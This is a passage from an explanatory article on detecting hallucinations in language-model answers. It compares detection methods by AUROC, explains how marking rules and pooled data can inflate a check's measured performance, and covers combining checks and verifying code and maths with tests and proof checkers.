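Parts of this ranking held for all four models. SAPLMA or a similar probe called MIND came first, asking the model whether its answer was right beat asking for a percentage, and perplexity beat semantic entropy. Other studies of small models agree on the main points. On short factual questions, *The First Token Knows* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.82 for the model's confidence in the first token of its answer, 0.79 for agreement in meaning and 0.70 for stated confidence. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026), most training-free methods averaged 0.52 to 0.73 on Llama 3.1 8B, while SAPLMA averaged 0.78.

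Semantic entropy may rank last in the table partly because of how it was set up. Li and colleagues drew five extra answers instead of ten and weighted each by its probability. If two long answers differ by 5 in log-probability, the more probable one gets over 99% of the weight, so the entropy is close to zero even if the answers contradict each other.

Other rankings depended on the task. On maths, asking the model whether it was right did better than perplexity for all four models, with an average of 0.79 against 0.71. On multilingual reading questions, perplexity did better for all four, averaging 0.70, while asking the model averaged 0.55, barely better than guessing.

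The size of the model can reverse a ranking too. Li and colleagues also ran seven of the question sets on Llama 3.3 70B. On those sets, the average score for stated confidence rose from 0.68 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.71 with the 70B model, while SelfCheckGPT's fell from 0.70 to 0.64. A possible explanation is that the larger model repeats more of its errors, as Tan and colleagues found in their experiments. All of these models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the exact figures may not carry over.

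Cherif ran a smaller comparison, with 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Across all the answers, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.69 and agreement had 0.64. An entailment check scored 0.58, semantic entropy 0.53, a separate model acting as judge 0.51, and a check that retrieved evidence 0.45. But when each combination of model and subject is weighted equally, agreement scores highest at 0.69, followed by self-evaluation at 0.63. Agreement did best on commonsense questions, where only 5 of the 200 answers were wrong.

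Cherif also reversed the scores of three methods after finding that they tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones. For the retrieval check, the reversal lowered the overall AUROC from 0.55 to 0.45. That check gave nearly every answer the same score, which suggests that it wasn't working properly, so its last place is poor evidence against looking things up.

### How a check can look better than it is

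To test a check, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies have marked answers by word overlap, using a measure called ROUGE-L:

overlap score = 2 × shared words in the same order / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

One common rule marks an answer right if its word-overlap score against the reference is at least 0.3. It marks "The capital of France is Paris" wrong when the reference is "Paris" (2 × 1/(6 + 1) = 0.29), and it marks "1 October 1989" right when the reference is "1 October 1998" (2 × 2/(3 + 3) = 0.67). Because the rule tends to mark long answers wrong, a check that simply gives long answers worse scores will seem to detect errors.

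*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much this matters by having GPT-4o-mini mark answers by their meaning instead. For Mistral 7B's answers to real Google queries, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 to 0.58. This is a 31% drop, and it removed about three-quarters of perplexity's advantage over guessing. The paper reports the drop as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy's average AUROC fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral, and barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B.

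The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. Under the overlap rule, this raised the AUROC on the Google queries from 0.85 to 0.96.

In another of the paper's tests, a check that used only the average length of ten answers did nearly as well as the established methods, even with GPT-4o-mini's marks:

| Check | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
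| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) got a different result for length in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They compared eight checks under seven ways of marking answers. Length alone was competitive when they marked answers by word overlap, but came last when a language model did the marking.

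The two studies may disagree because of refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counted a refusal as a wrong answer, and "I don't have enough information to answer that" is longer than a name or a date, so a length check would partly detect refusals, which a reader can recognize without software. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving refusals out. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found a similar problem in other tests, where existing methods were better at detecting answers that expressed uncertainty than at detecting actual hallucinations.

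Santilli and colleagues prove that marking errors do less harm if they are random. Suppose half the answers are wrong and a check has a true AUROC of 0.80. If 10% of the marks are wrong at random, its measured AUROC falls to 0.74, and the measured AUROC of every other check also moves towards 0.5. But if the marks and the check share a bias, such as one against long answers, the check can score higher than better ones. In the same study, people judged 450 answers, and marks from language models agreed best with their judgments. Marks from a language model can still be biased, particularly if the same model also does the checking.

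Pooling easy and hard questions can also inflate a check's score. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 hard questions wrong and 10 of 100 easy ones wrong. A check that flags every answer to the hard questions and none to the easy ones catches 90% of the errors and flags 10% of the right answers. Its AUROC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.9, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either group, where its AUROC is 0.5. Cherif's overall figures could be partly inflated in this way, because the share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5% on commonsense questions to 93% on questions about popular misconceptions.

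Reversing scores after seeing the results also makes weak checks look better. Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose the direction of each score, so none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), SelfCheckGPT scored 0.76 on one model that answers questions about medical images and 0.43 on another. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the 0.43 would become 0.57. A user without marked answers can't know which way to read the score.

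### New topics, new models and longer texts

The probes in the table had an advantage because Li and colleagues trained them on answers to the same sets of questions. Probes often do much worse on other material, as SAPLMA did on biomedical questions in Yao and colleagues' study. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested detectors based on individual neurons in six subject areas. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.78 in the area they came from and 0.56 elsewhere. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a detector for the medical model BioMistral scored 0.95 on the kind of research questions used in its training and 0.47 on medical exam questions.

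More elaborate designs don't necessarily help. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found no clear advantage for leading methods over simple probes, and both were close to guessing outside their training material. Detectors can also lose only part of their performance on new material. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested detectors on a different collection of texts from the one they were trained on. They scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though their training had included summaries.

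A probe seems to work on text from other models as long as it keeps reading the internal activity of the model it was trained on. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this by having the probe's own model read text that other models had written, and reports a loss of only about 0.02 to 0.04. A company could use this arrangement to check text from a commercial chatbot whose internal activity it can't see. Moving the probe itself to another model worked much worse. In a small pilot with three models of about 8 billion parameters, *CHORD* (2026) found that accuracy fell to near random when a probe trained on one model's internal activity had to read another's, where the same position in the list of numbers representing that activity can mean something else.

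A cutoff can fail on new material even if the ranking still holds. Cherif chose cutoffs on one subject and tested them on another, scoring them with F1, which is high only if a check finds most errors and raises few false alarms. Cutoffs from the subject with 93% wrong answers scored 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

Longer texts cause further trouble. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every check in the table was much better on short trivia questions than on one-sentence summaries of news articles:

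| Check | Trivia | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Asking whether the answer is right | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Agreement (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Trained probe (SAPLMA) | 0.87 | 0.63 |

A trivia question usually has one right answer, so variation between answers is a sign of doubt. Variation means less in summaries, because two good ones can pick different facts from the same article. Summaries are also harder to mark, so some of the gap between the two tasks may come from marking errors.

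A single score for a text of several paragraphs is hard to use even if it is accurate, because it doesn't show an editor which claim to look up. Checking each claim separately does, but it takes more work.

### What a second check adds

In the worked test on 1,000 answers, Check A passed 740, of which 20 were wrong. If a second check on those 740 also flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and its mistakes are independent of Check A's, it passes 4 of the 20 wrong answers and 576 of the 720 right ones. The error rate falls from 2.7% among the answers that passed Check A to 0.7% among the 580 that pass both checks.

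If the second check flags the same answers as Check A, it adds no information and the error rate stays at 2.7%. Most real pairs probably fall between these extremes. A second check that catches half of the 20 errors that Check A missed, and is otherwise independent, leaves 10 wrong answers among 586, or 1.7%.

The lower error rate also has a price, because two checks raise more false alarms than one. Someone with little time for follow-up could flag an answer only if both checks object:

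| Rule, with independent checks | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong among flags | Wrong among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check A alone | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% | 2.7% |
| Flag if either check objects | 96 of 100 | 324 of 900 | 23% | 0.7% |
| Flag if both object | 64 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 64% | 4.0% |

A hospital might choose the second rule, while a busy newsletter might choose the third. An editor can also use both rules by reading answers with two flags first, then those with one. This ranking has an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for either check alone.

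These gains depend on choosing checks that fail on different answers. Agreement and semantic entropy make a poor pair because both miss an error that the model repeats every time. Agreement pairs better with source lookup, which can expose a popular misconception that the model always repeats. Agreement can in turn expose an invented birthday when the reader has no source to check it against.

Even these two checks can both fail if the answer and the evidence come from the same page. Google's AI Overview repeated a claim about a hot-dog-eating championship that Thomas Germain had made up in a blog post. A chatbot that searched the web each time could easily find that post again, so its answers would agree with each other and its citation would support them.

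Experiments that combine signals have found gains, though smaller and less regular than the independent case suggests. Pawar and colleagues trained a classifier on both the agreement among a model's answers and their word probabilities. Versions of it came first in nearly half of their comparisons across four models and seven sets of tasks. For GPT-5.4, averaging their published scores over the seven sets gives these results:

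| Method, on GPT-5.4 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard semantic entropy | 0.55 |
| Word probabilities from ten answers | 0.69 |
| Best trained combination of both | 0.68 |

A fair test of a combination compares it with the better of its parts. Combining semantic entropy with word probabilities worked far better than semantic entropy alone, but no better than word probabilities alone, which needed no marked answers for training. The sets contained only 30 to 200 answers each, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful.

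Adding a poor signal can make a combined check worse. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) got its best AUROC from a simple average of two estimates by versions of the same trained checker. A classifier that also used the similarity between the answer and its source text had a lower AUROC. Similarity alone had an AUROC of about 0.38, because the false answers in that test used much the same vocabulary as the faithful ones.

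Another way to combine checks is to use the one that needs more computation only on risky answers. Cherif's version sends 40% of answers to a light entailment check and the rest to methods that need five more answers, which cuts computation by a factor of about 1.7. The reported AUROC of 0.63 is only a weighted average of the separate checks' scores, but the combined system's actual AUROC depends on how well it identifies risky answers, because an error sent to the entailment check may never reach the stronger methods.

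### Code and mathematics

Code can be tested directly, without relying on these indirect signals. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best check for each model had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.77 on programming problems. But the problems come with tests, and running a short program on them usually takes less than a second. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark the code instead of running the tests, so some of the marks may be wrong.

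A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test fails, either the program or the test is wrong, regardless of the model's stated confidence. Some mathematical answers are just as easy to test. If a model gives x = 2 as a solution of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, you can check it by substituting 2, which gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. This confirms the solution without a source, but it doesn't show that the model found every solution.

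Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but returns the last number. It passes a test with the list 1, 2, 3 and fails one with 3, 1, 2. Random tests can miss rare faults. A program that goes wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random tests. Tests of a program's results also give little evidence about other faults, such as security holes.

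A proof checker, a program such as Lean, gives stronger evidence. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results, so it covers all cases instead of a sample. Writing a proof in a form the program can read may take a lot of work, but checking the finished proof usually takes little.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the author declares the numbers as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A correct proof about a formula with such a subtraction may therefore not answer the original question. So a person has to read the statement, though not every line of the proof.

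Tests have the same weakness if the model that writes a program also writes its tests. If it takes "the last three months" to mean the last 90 days in both, the program will pass, even if the user meant calendar months.
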